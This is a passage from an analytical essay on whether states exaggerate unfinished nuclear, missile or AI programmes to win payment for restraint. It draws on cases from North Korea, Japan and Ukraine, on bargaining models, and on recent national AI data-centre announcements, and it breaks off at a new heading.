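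Wisconsin Project's *North Korea Missile Update* (2000) cites a State Department estimate that North Korea had sold nearly $1 billion worth of missiles over the previous decade, or a little under $100 million a year. North Korea was asking for about ten times that annual figure, and the true gap was wider, because a state that stops selling missiles also saves the cost of making them. The estimate may have missed some sales, and the North may have expected more customers after its 1998 launch. Its negotiator also wanted payment for "political" losses, which nobody could check, and the demand may have been an opening bid. The exports were real, but North Korea seems to have exaggerated their worth.

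The United States refused to pay North Korea any cash. Wagner, in *U.S.-North Korea Missile, Terrorism Talks Resume*, quotes the US negotiator Robert Einhorn, who objected to "cash compensation for stopping what it shouldn't be doing in the first place". Einhorn offered instead to move step by step towards normal economic relations. Because he rejected the principle of paying cash, not just the amount, the episode is poor evidence on whether a payer would have detected a smaller exaggeration.

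North Korea did get something for holding back its missile tests. In September 1999 it agreed to suspend long-range launches while talks continued, and the United States eased sanctions the following June. The pause lasted until 2006, although North Korea continued to work on engines on the ground. Here too it had made a false claim about a real programme, announcing that its August 1998 rocket had put a satellite into orbit. Although the launch failed, the rocket was more advanced than US intelligence had expected because it had a third stage.

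It was harder to tell whether North Korea would give up the missiles themselves. In July 2000 its leader, Kim Jong Il, reportedly told the Russian president that he would if other countries launched satellites for him. The next month he reportedly said he had been joking, though English extracts from the same conversation seemed to repeat the offer. His negotiators had meanwhile told the Americans that missile development was not up for discussion. A US official later wrote that a deal had been "tantalizingly close" when President Clinton left office, but the two sides had still not agreed how to verify one.

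### Were the missiles of 2012 fakes?

On 15 April 2012 North Korea paraded six missiles through Pyongyang on heavy trucks. They looked like intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) that could move by road and so hide from an attacker. Western analysts called the type the KN-08. Two German engineers, Markus Schiller and Robert Schmucker, called the display "A Dog And Pony Show". Voice of America's *Analysts Say North Korea Faked New Missiles* (2012) reported that they found a mixture of liquid-fuel and solid-fuel parts that could never fly together, casings that seemed too thin for flight, and differences between the missiles.

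Most analysts agreed that these were models but disagreed about whether a real missile would follow. Jeffrey Lewis, in Arms Control Wonk's *Real Fake Missiles?* (2012), suggested that they might be "real fakes", built while developing a working design. US intelligence had spotted two mock-ups in North Korea in 1994, and the North flew similar rockets in 1998 and 2006. David Wright, a physicist, said in ABC News' *North Korea's Missiles Are Fakes, Analysts Say* (2012) that nobody knew whether there was anything behind the models, but that so few flight tests suggested a programme at an early stage.

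The North paraded the type again in July 2013. This time the fuel ports were in the same place on each missile, and the rivets resembled those on wreckage from a satellite launcher that the North had flown successfully in December 2012. Lewis and John Schilling, an aerospace engineer, argued in 38 North's *Real Fake Missiles* that engineers had settled on a design. Schilling (2013), in *A Revised Assessment of the North Korean KN-08 ICBM*, had worked out several ways to build such a missile, mostly from engines that the North had or probably had, with ranges from 5,500 to over 11,000 kilometres. He and Lewis also asked whom a hoax was supposed to fool, since American and Russian intelligence services had better evidence than parade photographs, though Schilling still thought a hoax plausible.

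Schiller and Schmucker, writing with J. James Kim in the Asan Institute's *Assessment of North Korea's Latest ICBM Mock-Up*, did not change their view. They suggested that the North had improved its models because people abroad had laughed at the old ones. They judged that the engine compartment was at most a third of the length it needed to be. They knew of only five engine tests in 2013, which might have been for other rockets, whereas SpaceX had fired one revised engine 28 times to qualify it.

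They also gave a reason to bluff other than payment. An enemy is less likely to attack a weak state such as North Korea if it is unsure whether that state has a working missile. Yet they accepted that a real programme might exist, if only because engineers would not dare to refuse their leader one. In that case the engineers might be misleading their own government as well as foreign ones, and a state could exaggerate its programme without knowing it.

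North Korea flew an ICBM, the Hwasong-14, twice in July 2017, and a larger one, the Hwasong-15, that November. Lewis and Schilling had been right that the parades pointed towards a working mobile ICBM, but less right about which one. No flight of the paraded design is known, and the Hwasong-14 had two stages where the paraded models had three, and a main engine that Schilling had not considered. Schiller and Schmucker had been right that the objects on the trucks were not weapons and that the North still needed time, since more than five years passed between the first parade and the first flight. But anyone who concluded from their analysis that there was nothing to worry about would have been badly wrong. The tests do not prove that a serious effort was already under way in 2012, because the North could have started or restarted it after the parade.

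Anyone paying North Korea for restraint in 2012 would have overpaid if they had taken the parade as proof of finished missiles, but dismissing it as a show would have meant missing a chance to stop the missiles. In the end nobody paid. Earlier that year the United States had agreed to provide about $240 million in food aid if North Korea suspended its tests and stopped producing nuclear material at Yongbyon, but it dropped the deal after North Korea tried to launch a satellite in April.

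### What was North Korea bargaining for?

*The Unraveling of North Korea's Proliferation Blackmail Strategy* (Volpe, 2017) describes the North's diplomacy as blackmail backed by a real threat. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the ruling Kim family needed new patrons and found that the prospect of a North Korean bomb could win concessions from the United States. Volpe thinks this worked best in the early 1990s, when plutonium production was just starting, because the threat was believable and the North had fairly little to give up by stopping. Once the North had large amounts of plutonium and had tested a weapon, it was no longer willing to stop, and a more dangerous programme brought it no more leverage.

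Volpe adds that the North Koreans may have liked to pretend that a cheap halt was still possible. If so, North Korea, unlike a bluffer, had the programme it was offering to give up, but meant to keep it.

Critics in Congress thought that North Korea's blackmail was working. The North Korea Advisory Group's *Report to The Speaker, U.S. House of Representatives* (1999) calculated that US aid had grown from nothing to more than $270 million a year, and had totalled $645 million over five years, while North Korea's missiles improved. Much of this aid was food for a starving population, not payment for restraint, but the group argued that aid of any kind freed other resources for weapons.

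Sigal and von Hippel reject the conventional account, in which the United States acted in good faith and North Korea cheated. Following Hecker, they describe a two-track strategy in which the North developed weapons while seeking better relations with the United States, partly as protection against domination by China. On this view, the North showed Hecker the plutonium in 2004 and a hall of some 2,000 centrifuges in 2010 both to invite negotiations and to warn him what would happen without them. Hecker blames Washington for missing several chances, as when it abandoned a working freeze in 2002 because of the enrichment programme. But he also believes that in 2009 the North set a "trap" for the new Obama administration, planning a satellite launch that would bring sanctions and so provide an excuse for a nuclear test.

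Lawrence argues that North Korea wanted light-water reactors in the 1994 deal because they would keep the United States committed. Power stations burning fossil fuel would have been cheaper and quicker to build, and easier to connect to North Korea's grid, so a state that only wanted a reward should have preferred them. But North Korea feared that the United States would lose interest once the North had disarmed. Construction accounts for around 70% of the cost of nuclear power, so the builders would have spent billions before they saw any return, and the North would have depended on foreign fuel for decades. Both sides would therefore have lost a lot by walking away. North Korea delayed the agreement to make sure that the United States itself would be responsible for the project.

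This explains the reactors better than blackmail does, but it does not explain the requests for $300 million and for $1 billion a year in cash, which would not have committed either side to anything. North Korea may well have wanted both a lasting settlement and as much money as it could get. Lawrence himself observes that its negotiators often dropped awkward demands when the United States gave way on something else, which suggests that they had overstated their minimum terms.

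### Which claims were exaggerated?

North Korea's clearest exaggeration was the price it put on its missile exports. It also overstated its progress at the 2012 parade and when it announced that it had a satellite in orbit, and the reported threat of four nuclear missiles was probably an exaggeration too. None of these claims led to a traceable payment. All of them concerned weapons that North Korea was building or went on to build, so it was overstating its progress or its price rather than bluffing.

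The United States paid when it had its own evidence. IAEA inspectors had been inside Yongbyon, and the 1998 rocket had flown over Japan, so the Agreed Framework and the pause in missile tests both restrained programmes that existed. Uncertainty may still have raised the price in 1994, when nobody outside North Korea knew how much plutonium it had, and in 2008 the North was still resisting full verification of its past production. The United States also bargained over Kumchang-ri, which turned out to be an empty tunnel. The site was ambiguous from the start, and American analysts misread it without any false claim from North Korea, so ignoring the North's boasts would not have prevented that bargaining.

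## When have other states turned an unfinished nuclear programme into concessions?

North Korea is one of several states that have bargained with latency, the technical capacity to build a nuclear weapon without yet having one. Most of the others were American allies. *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe 2018) lists Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea, which wanted more military help from the United States, and Japan, which wanted territory back. Some of these governments probably never meant to build a bomb, so their cases show what a state can gain by overstating its intentions.

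### Why more capacity can buy less

A state that demands payment for not building a bomb has to convince the other side that it will build one if refused and stop if paid. Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, argues that technical progress makes the threat more believable and the promise less so. Without a plant to enrich uranium or extract plutonium, a state cannot make the explosive material for a bomb, so its threat is mostly empty, and other governments can still stop the programme by cutting off supplies or bombing the site. A state that could make a bomb's worth of material at short notice is much more frightening, but it could break its promise before anyone had time to react.

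Volpe concludes that a state bargains best when it has only just become able to make this material. After that, it has to do more to make its promise of restraint believable. The other side wants deeper cuts and closer inspection. It may also want the state to put itself at risk, for instance by leaving its plants above ground where an enemy could bomb them, or by depending on foreign fuel. Scientists, officers and politicians at home also come to depend on the programme, so a leader who would like to trade it away may be unable to. In a later piece for the NPS Foundation, Volpe compared the resulting leverage to an upside-down U.

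His theory suggests which states would want to lie about their progress, though lying is not its main subject. A state with too little capacity gains by overstating its progress, while one with too much gains by understating it. North Korea may have done the latter when it implied that its programme could still be halted cheaply.

### Japan and Okinawa

Apart from North Korea, Japan is the case Volpe documents most fully. After the Second World War the United States kept control of Okinawa, where it had a large military base, and of other Japanese islands. In 1957 Prime Minister Kishi asked for them back. He also told his cabinet that nuclear weapons would be acceptable for self-defence. But Japan had begun its nuclear energy programme only the year before and relied on the United States for technology and fuel. Volpe found no public evidence that the Eisenhower administration worried about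 a Japanese bomb, and the new security treaty of 1960 left the islands under American control.

By 1964 Japan had built its own reactor, separated small amounts of plutonium in laboratories and decided to acquire a commercial reprocessing plant. China tested its first bomb that October. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato then told the US ambassador that it was "only common sense" for Japan to have nuclear weapons too. When he met President Johnson in January 1965, he alternated between China's bomb and Okinawa without openly making one conditional on the other. In June, American officials estimated that Japan could test a device as early as 1971 and then make 10 to 30 weapons a year. They called its capacity to build a nuclear force a "near-certainty" and were unsure only whether it would choose to build one.

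Sato won the return of the smaller Bonin Islands in November 1967 without making a nuclear commitment in return. In 1968 Japan declined to sign the NPT. In January 1969, after talks about Okinawa had stalled, Sato told the US ambassador that his own non-nuclear principles were "nonsense". In August his foreign minister told the US secretary of state that Japan would sign only after a deal on Okinawa. President Nixon agreed to return the island that November, and Japan signed the treaty in February 1970.

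Volpe's own evidence suggests that Japan was unlikely to build a bomb. Japan depended on foreign trade, which sanctions would have damaged, and its nuclear suppliers could cut it off if it used their technology for weapons. It also wanted to keep American protection. So Sato probably exaggerated Japan's willingness to build a bomb, but he did not need to exaggerate its ability, which the Americans had worked out for themselves.

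It is harder to say how much this helped Sato recover Okinawa. Defence Secretary McNamara told him in 1967 that the islands "were bound to revert to Japan" and that the real question was what would happen to the bases. Nixon also wanted Japan to sell fewer textiles to the United States and spend more on defence. At the final summit Sato said that Japan need not hurry to sign the NPT, and Nixon replied that each country should do so in its own time, which would be surprising if he was returning Okinawa in exchange for a signature. Volpe thinks the ministers had already settled that exchange, but the record is also consistent with the United States returning Okinawa mainly to save the alliance and being glad to get a signature as well.

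### What the others asked for and got

Volpe's other cases are more varied.

| State | What it could build | What it wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 1960s | Ran a small reprocessing plant from 1966 | Military assistance and support for its demands in NATO | Volpe counts the episode as a success |
| West Germany, from 1969 | Began enriching uranium in 1969 and opened a pilot reprocessing plant in 1971 | Concessions from Moscow for signing the NPT | Some minor concessions from Washington |
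| South Korea, 1975 | Had French contracts for a reactor and a reprocessing plant, but nothing running | An end to US troop withdrawals | A US threat to the whole alliance, after which it cancelled the French contract |
| Pakistan, late 1970s and 1980s | Enriched uranium from 1978, but made little of weapons grade before 1985 | Military and economic aid | More US military support, though it later built weapons |
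| Libya, 2003 | Had tested a few groups of centrifuges and packed them away | Sanctions relief and normal relations | Sanctions relief, for giving up the programme |
| Iran, 2003–2005 | Was testing centrifuges and building an enrichment plant | Security guarantees and sanctions relief | A limited European offer, then deadlock |
| Iran, 2013 | Could make a bomb's worth of uranium quickly | Sanctions relief | A temporary deal, after years of sanctions |

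Italy came closest to bluffing. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, whom Volpe quotes, writes that its diplomats kept bringing up atomic weapons but "did not really intend to go nuclear". South Korea, which had less capacity and apparently more determination, received a threat instead of a reward. If these two cases are typical, a state asked for concessions responds more to what the other state can build than to how much it wants to build it.

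Libya fits the theory less well. Volpe puts it among the successful bargainers with a moderate threat, but Libya had packed away its centrifuges, so it was hardly threatening to use them. He also says Libya's government hoped to avoid being overthrown, which may explain the deal better.

Volpe's threshold for enough capacity is also somewhat flexible. He requires a working enrichment or reprocessing technology, but he includes Japan in the mid-1960s because it was on the verge of mastering reprocessing. Its commercial reprocessing plant did not start operating until 1977. He places South Korea, which had also turned to France for a plant, below the threshold. This is defensible because Japan was much further advanced, but a researcher who knows how each case ended can easily set the threshold to fit the outcomes.

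States have tried the same tactic with even less of a programme. Spain showed Henry Kissinger a study in 1973 indicating that it could build a bomb quickly, according to War on the Rocks. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe, 2017) recounts that Saudi Arabia promised in 2015 to match Iran's enrichment capability while seeking a defence treaty and arms from the United States. Producing a study or making a promise takes almost no resources, much like announcing a plan for a national AI model.

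These cases cannot give a success rate. *Atomic Ambiguity*, a statistical study of latency and cooperation, counts 31 states that have at some time been able to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium. Volpe's 2015 list of those that bargained with this ability has seven. He leaves out Argentina and Brazil, which did not tie demands to their programmes, and Iraq, which wanted a weapon rather than concessions. Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) says the tactic failed for many states. But much of the evidence comes from American archives, which include only the threats that officials noticed and thought worth recording. A hint that everyone ignored would leave little trace, and a bluff that was never detected would look like a real programme.

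### Ukraine's inherited weapons

Ukraine bargained over weapons that already existed. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads were on Ukrainian territory, along with 176 intercontinental missiles and several dozen bombers. Ukraine had physical custody of them, but Moscow kept the launch codes.

Ukraine could not exaggerate the size of this arsenal, since Russia knew what it had left behind. It was less clear whether Ukraine could take full control of the weapons or wanted to. Ukraine had engineers and a factory that had made Soviet missiles, but no industry for producing warheads or the material inside them. It would have struggled to maintain an arsenal for long without Russian help.

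Ukraine's declared intentions changed. In 1990 its parliament announced that the country would not accept, make or acquire nuclear weapons, and in May 1992 the government promised to join the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons. But in July 1993 parliament claimed ownership of the weapons. That November it approved a treaty to cut strategic arms, but on terms that would have eliminated only 36% of the launchers and 42% of the warheads.

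Two months later the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States reached a deal. Ukraine would send all the warheads to Russia, and Russia would compensate it for the uranium in them by supplying fuel for Ukrainian power stations. Ukraine also wanted binding security guarantees, but in Budapest in December 1994 it got weaker assurances, in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

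Some members of Ukraine's parliament sincerely wanted to keep the weapons. But the government never committed to the industry that a lasting arsenal would have needed, and it gave up its claim once the terms improved. It probably overstated its will to keep the weapons more than its ability to use them. The exaggeration mattered less to the payers than it would have in Japan's case, because the uranium was worth something as fuel even if Ukraine could never have fired a missile. The assurances Ukraine received proved less reliable than the fuel, since Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Other governments may conclude that Ukraine accepted too little, and ask for more.

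### Does latency pay on average?

Case studies of states that bargained cannot show whether latency helps the average state that has it. Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, examined data on military disputes and bargaining, counting a state as latent if it had enrichment or reprocessing facilities. They concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Latent states were no less likely than others to be the target of a military dispute, and they were more likely to start one and to face American sanctions. Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach, who compiled a dataset of these facilities, had found in 2015 that rivals targeted latent states less often. The two studies used different research designs, so any protection latency gives is probably too small to appear under both.

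Mehta and Whitlark's result doesn't refute Volpe, because their average covers many states that never asked for anything, and a concession like Okinawa would not appear in a count of disputes or sanctions. States that already expect trouble may also be the ones that seek latency, in which case latency would not cause all the trouble that follows. Whitlark and Mehta (2019) still wrote of latency that "very little is actually known about it".

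### Why would a state take the money?

Spaniel's *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (2019) shows how a deal can last despite the commitment problem. In his model, two states bargain repeatedly with no fixed end, and one can pay to build weapons that would strengthen its position from then on.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that this state gets benefits worth 30 a year from its rival. With nuclear weapons it would get 50, but the weapons would cost it the equivalent of 10 a year, leaving 40. So it will accept a standing offer of 40 or a little more. The rival would rather give 40 than 50, and the 10 it saves equals what the state would have spent on weapons. If the rival later stops paying, the state builds the weapons and the rival has to give 50. If the state takes the payment and builds them anyway, it spends 10 a year to raise its benefits from 40 to 50 and gains nothing.

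The rival can sometimes get restraint without paying for it. If weapons cost the equivalent of 25 a year, building them would leave the state with only 25, less than the 30 it already has. The state will also hold back if it believes that building would start a war. In Spaniel's model, then, the rival pays states that would gain from building weapons and that the threat of war does not deter.

The payments last only as long as the state could still build a weapon. Spaniel (2016) points out in *Bargaining Over the Bomb* that a state that expects to lose this ability also expects the payments to end, so it may build while it can. The serious AI state with departing researchers and ageing chips had the same problem. A payer that insists the state dismantle everything may therefore make its own promise to keep paying harder to believe.

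A rival unsure of the state's ability faces Powell's risk-return trade-off, and Spaniel finds that its best offer may leave some risk of weapons. In the example, suppose the rival cannot tell whether weapons would cost the state 10 a year or 25, and puts the probability of the lower cost at q. An offer of 40 prevents weapons in either case. An offer of 30 satisfies the high-cost state, but the low-cost state builds and the rival then gives it 50. Ignoring the delay while it builds, the lower offer costs the rival on average

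30(1 − q) + 50q = 30 + 20q

This is more than 40 only if q is above one half. A high-cost state gains 10 a year if it pushes the rival's estimate from just below one half to just above. The low-cost state gets about 40 whether it builds or takes the payment, so in this example the state with the weaker programme has more reason to exaggerate.

In *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*, Benson and Wen (2011) model uncertainty about how much a state wants nuclear weapons, rather than about its costs. A "motivated" government values the weapons highly, a "normal" one gains little from them, and only the government knows which it is. The other side must decide whether to pay it or force it to disarm. Sato's government in Japan looks like a normal one that wanted the Americans to fear it might become motivated.

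### When does the best offer come?

Exaggerating progress can also bring on an attack. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a rival that sees a programme only imperfectly. Without a deal, the rival attacks once success seems close. Because it can misjudge the programme's progress, it may be surprised by a finished weapon or fight a "mistaken" war against a programme that was less advanced than it seemed.

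Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* (2017) summarises evidence from 219 cases. In peacetime, the likelihood of a preventive attack was about 6% when observers thought a programme was less than four years from success, and 1.9% when they thought it was further away. Even 6% of all 219 cases would be only 13 attacks, so these percentages are based on few events. Governments seriously considered attacking far more often than they attacked, and were more than fourteen times as likely to consider it when success seemed near.

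In *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), Bas and Coe ask when a deal can prevent such a conflict. They expect deals early, when a programme is rudimentary, or late, when the other side believes it is close to success, but not in between. A late deal has to be more generous, but it is also backed by a stronger threat, since a state that breaks it faces immediate conflict and not just sanctions. A state that expects the more generous offer later will refuse the early one and continue its programme. Bas and Coe report that the historical record supports these predictions.

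Volpe, by contrast, expects a state to get the best bargain midway through its programme. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as midway, since a first enrichment plant could count as early progress on another scale. But Volpe also expects the net reward to shrink as a state nears the bomb, while Bas and Coe expect the offer to grow. Iran got a deal late, as Bas and Coe would predict, but Volpe describes its rewards as modest and its losses as heavy. Bas and Coe's theory gives a state halfway to a bomb a reason to seem closer than it is, though Volpe's suggests that doing so may discourage the other side from offering a deal.

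### Would AI have a middle range?

No state has yet sold restraint on frontier AI, so applying any of this to AI is inference. Nuclear programmes have a fairly clear threshold, the ability to make fissile material, and crossing it is slow. Japan took eight years to get its first centrifuge plant running with foreign help, and Iran took seventeen under tighter export controls. AI capacity grows with chips, power and skill, and no single facility marks when a state becomes a plausible contender, so many more governments could claim to be partway there. The blogger guywj, in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, thinks Europe cannot compete at the frontier and suggests "AI latency" as an alternative. A payer would struggle to tell how far a government with such a policy was from a frontier model.

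Faster progress would make this harder. Sato bargained for almost five years, which gave American analysts time to study Japan's reactors and trade. If an AI programme could move from plausible to dangerous within months, a payer would have to decide on older and thinner evidence. A weak state would then find it easier to push the payer's estimate above the one-half threshold in the example. A payer that expected exaggeration might reject all such claims, and a state with a serious programme would then go unpaid and keep building.

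The promise to stop would also be hard to believe, because a government can copy a trained model and hide the copy, so it cannot easily prove that it has given the model up. Chips are bulkier, and inspectors can count them. A state may therefore be best placed to sell restraint when it owns enough chips to make the threat plausible but has not trained a frontier model. That advantage could be short-lived if the cost of catching up keeps falling.

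The nuclear cases suggest that a state gains little by inventing capacity. Kishi had no fuel-cycle technology to back up his hints and got nothing for them. Sato and the Italians had real facilities but overstated their willingness to use them for weapons. The closest match in AI would be a government that runs large data centres for ordinary commercial purposes and starts talking about training a frontier model when someone is willing to pay for restraint.

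## Are states exaggerating their AI programmes now?

Several governments have announced much more AI computing capacity than they run. A government can announce a plan in good faith and then finish it late or never, so the gap alone does not show that these governments are exaggerating. If a payer began offering money for restraint, it would have to judge how much of the announced capacity they would build without the payment.

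### What is running

Announcements usually give a data centre's size as electrical power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). The research organisation Epoch AI tracks 99 sites, most of them in the United States, which add up to 15.7 GW. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1,246 MW. American sites also include capacity that is only planned. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Amazon's New Carlisle campus at 1,037 MW out of a planned 1,925 MW.

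In other countries, the gap between announced and built capacity is wider. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists projects of roughly a gigawatt or more that countries have announced. Those in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea and Canada total about 21 GW, more than all the capacity Epoch tracks.

| Country | Announced | Running |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | A 5 GW campus (May 2025) | Nothing at the campus (November 2026), though buildings for 200 MW were complete by 8 December |
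| Saudi Arabia | Up to 500 MW (May 2025), then more than 6 GW (September 2026) | Some systems of undisclosed size (September 2026) |
| France | A 1.4 GW campus (May 2025), then pledges for about 10 GW (June 2026) | The first part of a 44 MW site (June 2026) |
| India | A 3 GW site (early 2025) | About 1,520 MW of data centres of every kind, not just for AI (end of 2025) |

Except for India, the last column covers particular sites and not the whole country. France, for instance, also has a public supercomputer, Jean Zay.

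A government makes a false claim if it misdescribes what exists or announces something it does not intend to build, but not if a project it intended to build is merely late.

The Emirati plan has slipped, but only slightly so far. G42, a state-backed AI company, is building the campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners. The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* reported that the first project there, the 1 GW Stargate UAE, would have 200 MW running in 2026. By December 2025 the builders expected to finish that part in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). On 18 November 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) still showed nothing running. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on 8 December that the two buildings were complete, and Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction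 milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that commissioning was about to begin. Epoch expects these buildings to hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100 chips, about a sixth of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

The rest of the 5 GW is less certain. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, cites six unnamed people who said officials were revising the plan because Iran had fired missiles and drones at Gulf states hosting American forces. The single campus would probably become a network of sites across the country, some perhaps underground. G42 replied that work was going as planned but that the details were under continuous review. Its account is more optimistic than the sources', but it is not a false statement about capacity.

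Saudi Arabia's AI targets have grown much faster than its installations. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) traces the plans of Humain, the state-owned AI company. In May 2025 it planned up to 500 MW over five years. That November it announced up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, some of them in the United States. In October 2026 it announced an expansion of up to 84 MW, or about 27,000 chips, with the first 14 MW starting late in the year. That is less than 5% of the 600,000, and Humain did not say whether it counted towards the earlier targets. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported in September that a first set of Humain's AMD chips was already serving customers.

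Humain is also paying for construction. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported that Humain had begun building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus on the Red Sea. Later in September it chose a contractor for the infrastructure of a 6 GW campus, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). In October it was still inviting bids for a 100 MW centre in Riyadh, a contract that MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) valued at about $1 billion. A company that only wanted publicity wouldn't need to do this much, though none of it shows that Humain will ever reach 6 GW.

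France's headline figures are in euros, and sources disagree on the total. Nachez (2026), in *Choose France 2026*, counted €93 billion of investment announced at a government summit in June. Of this, €45 billion was a firm commitment from the Japanese company SoftBank, and the rest was a mix of maximum amounts that depended on conditions and plans spread over years. Chang (2026), in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*, gave a higher total for the same summit and said the pledges aimed at about 10 GW. Chang also reported that French officials had warned of delays over grid connections and permits. A government trying to present distant plans as firm would probably not have given that warning.

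The 1.4 GW campus near Paris was due to start construction in the second half of 2026 and to operate by 2028, according to DC Byte's *Paris AI Campus*. Le Fil IA's *L'Institut Paris Région prévient que la puissance des data centers franciliens pourrait* (2026) reports that environmental groups have brought six legal challenges against it. Far less capacity is known to be running. The French developer Mistral had switched on the first part of a 44 MW site by June, according to ChatAI's *Mistral Brings New AI Infrastructure Online as France Expands Its AI Footprint* (2026), an AI-assisted rewrite of an Nvidia post.

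India's best-known plan belongs to a private conglomerate, Reliance, so it is weak evidence about the Indian state. Data Center Knowledge's *India's Reliance Is Building Massive 3GW Data Center* described a 3 GW site at Jamnagar. In June 2026 Reliance and Meta agreed to build 168 MW there, under 6% of the original figure, and Data Center Map's *Meta Jamnagar* lists it as "Announced". There is a similar gap across the country. Knight Frank's *India Data Centre Market Update 2025* counted 322 MW under construction and more than 8 GW committed or planned, a ratio of about one to 25. Baxi, writing on a personal website, put the capacity already running at 1,520 MW, most of which presumably does ordinary computing.

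Nothing here shows a government lying about what it has. But accurate capacity figures can still mislead a payer, because much of this capacity would serve foreign companies. OpenAI is to use Stargate UAE, and Meta would use the Jamnagar site. An unnamed American customer would take 50 of Humain's 84 MW, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). A host government could perhaps close such a site, but it could not train its own frontier model there without taking the machines from the tenants.

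### What were the announcements for?

The published motives are mostly commercial. Humain was hoping to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors in September 2026, while promoting its plans for more than 6 GW, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). The Saudi newspaper adds that both Gulf states want to depend less on oil and gas, and have promoted themselves to AI developers as reliable sources of land and plentiful power. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported that G42's chief executive has presented AI services as a possible Emirati export.

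These ambitions had some substance. Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, thought the Gulf states were well placed to play a major role in AI and pointed to large projects that state-backed companies had already started. He finished the first version in late February, just as the war with Iran was beginning.

In France, domestic politics and prestige matter more. The Paypers' *France secures EUR 93 bln in investment* (2026) reports that President Macron presented the summit's pledges as a milestone in making France competitive in AI, at a time when unemployment had risen above 8%. The 71 projects should create more than 15,600 jobs. Macron had publicised €109 billion of private investment at an AI summit in Paris a year earlier, so his government also had to show that the first round was producing results. In January 2026 a French government (2026)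 press release described data-centre projects as gradually taking shape. Observatoire des multinationales' *Behind the data center boom in France* (2026) argues that the policy, which the government defends in the name of "digital sovereignty", will mainly benefit large American technology companies and the financial sector.

A government seeking investment needs to assure investors that its AI project will go ahead without interruption. To seek payment for restraint, it would have to present the project as dangerous and suggest that it might stop for the right price, which would alarm those investors. The Gulf and French announcements focus on customers, jobs, land and electricity, and do not offer to stop anything. If the announcements exaggerate at all, the exaggeration seems aimed at investors. The same governments could still use these figures later to seek payment for restraint, and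 the figures would be more convincing because they were first published for another purpose.

Publicity has also brought security risks. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed the location to Reuters, which said it had not been publicly known. Iranian attacks had already damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Mueller warned that a state might provoke an attack by seeming close to a breakthrough, whereas Iran objected to the American connection and not to any Emirati model. Even so, a government that boasts of a huge AI site now has to consider how hostile states might respond.

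### Chips in return for commitments

The UAE's 2025 agreement with the United States is the closest thing so far to a restraint payment. Washington had restricted exports of advanced technology to the UAE because of the country's close ties with China, but it agreed to let the UAE have Nvidia's AI chips and other American technology. In return, Reuters reports, the UAE promised to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres belonging to Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

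So the UAE did obtain valuable chips by giving up its relationship with Chinese partners. But it did not promise to limit its AI development, and the chips will let it do more. A state paid for restraint would have to accept less computing at home, whereas this agreement gives the UAE more, with American partners instead of Chinese ones.

In such a negotiation, the UAE could have exaggerated the appeal of the Chinese alternative, just as O'Keefe expects a rival supplier to raise the price of his own scheme. It could also have proposed an oversized campus to justify a larger supply of chips. It would not have needed to threaten to build frontier AI alone, and that threat would have been hard to believe while it depended on American chips. Epoch cites reports that G42 or Oracle may acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year for the project. Humain's plans imply about 3 kilowatts per chip,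 and at that rate 5 GW would need roughly 1.6 million chips, or 16 years of this allowance. Other tenants may bring their own chips, and Washington may raise the limit, but Washington will largely decide how many chips the campus gets.

Public accounts of the deal don't suggest that exaggerating its AI ambitions helped the UAE, but they are limited evidence. Sato's hints of a Japanese bomb became known through American archives, and nobody outside the two governments can yet read the equivalent papers on the Gulf negotiations.

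Other states may have better things to bargain with than a threatened programme. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) suggest India as a developing country that could demand a share of AI's benefits, because it is OpenAI's second-largest market and an important one for Google. India would struggle to exaggerate this advantage because the companies know how many Indian customers they have. If its market gives it enough bargaining power, India also has less need to invent a frontier project.

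### Who else gains from a bigger number?

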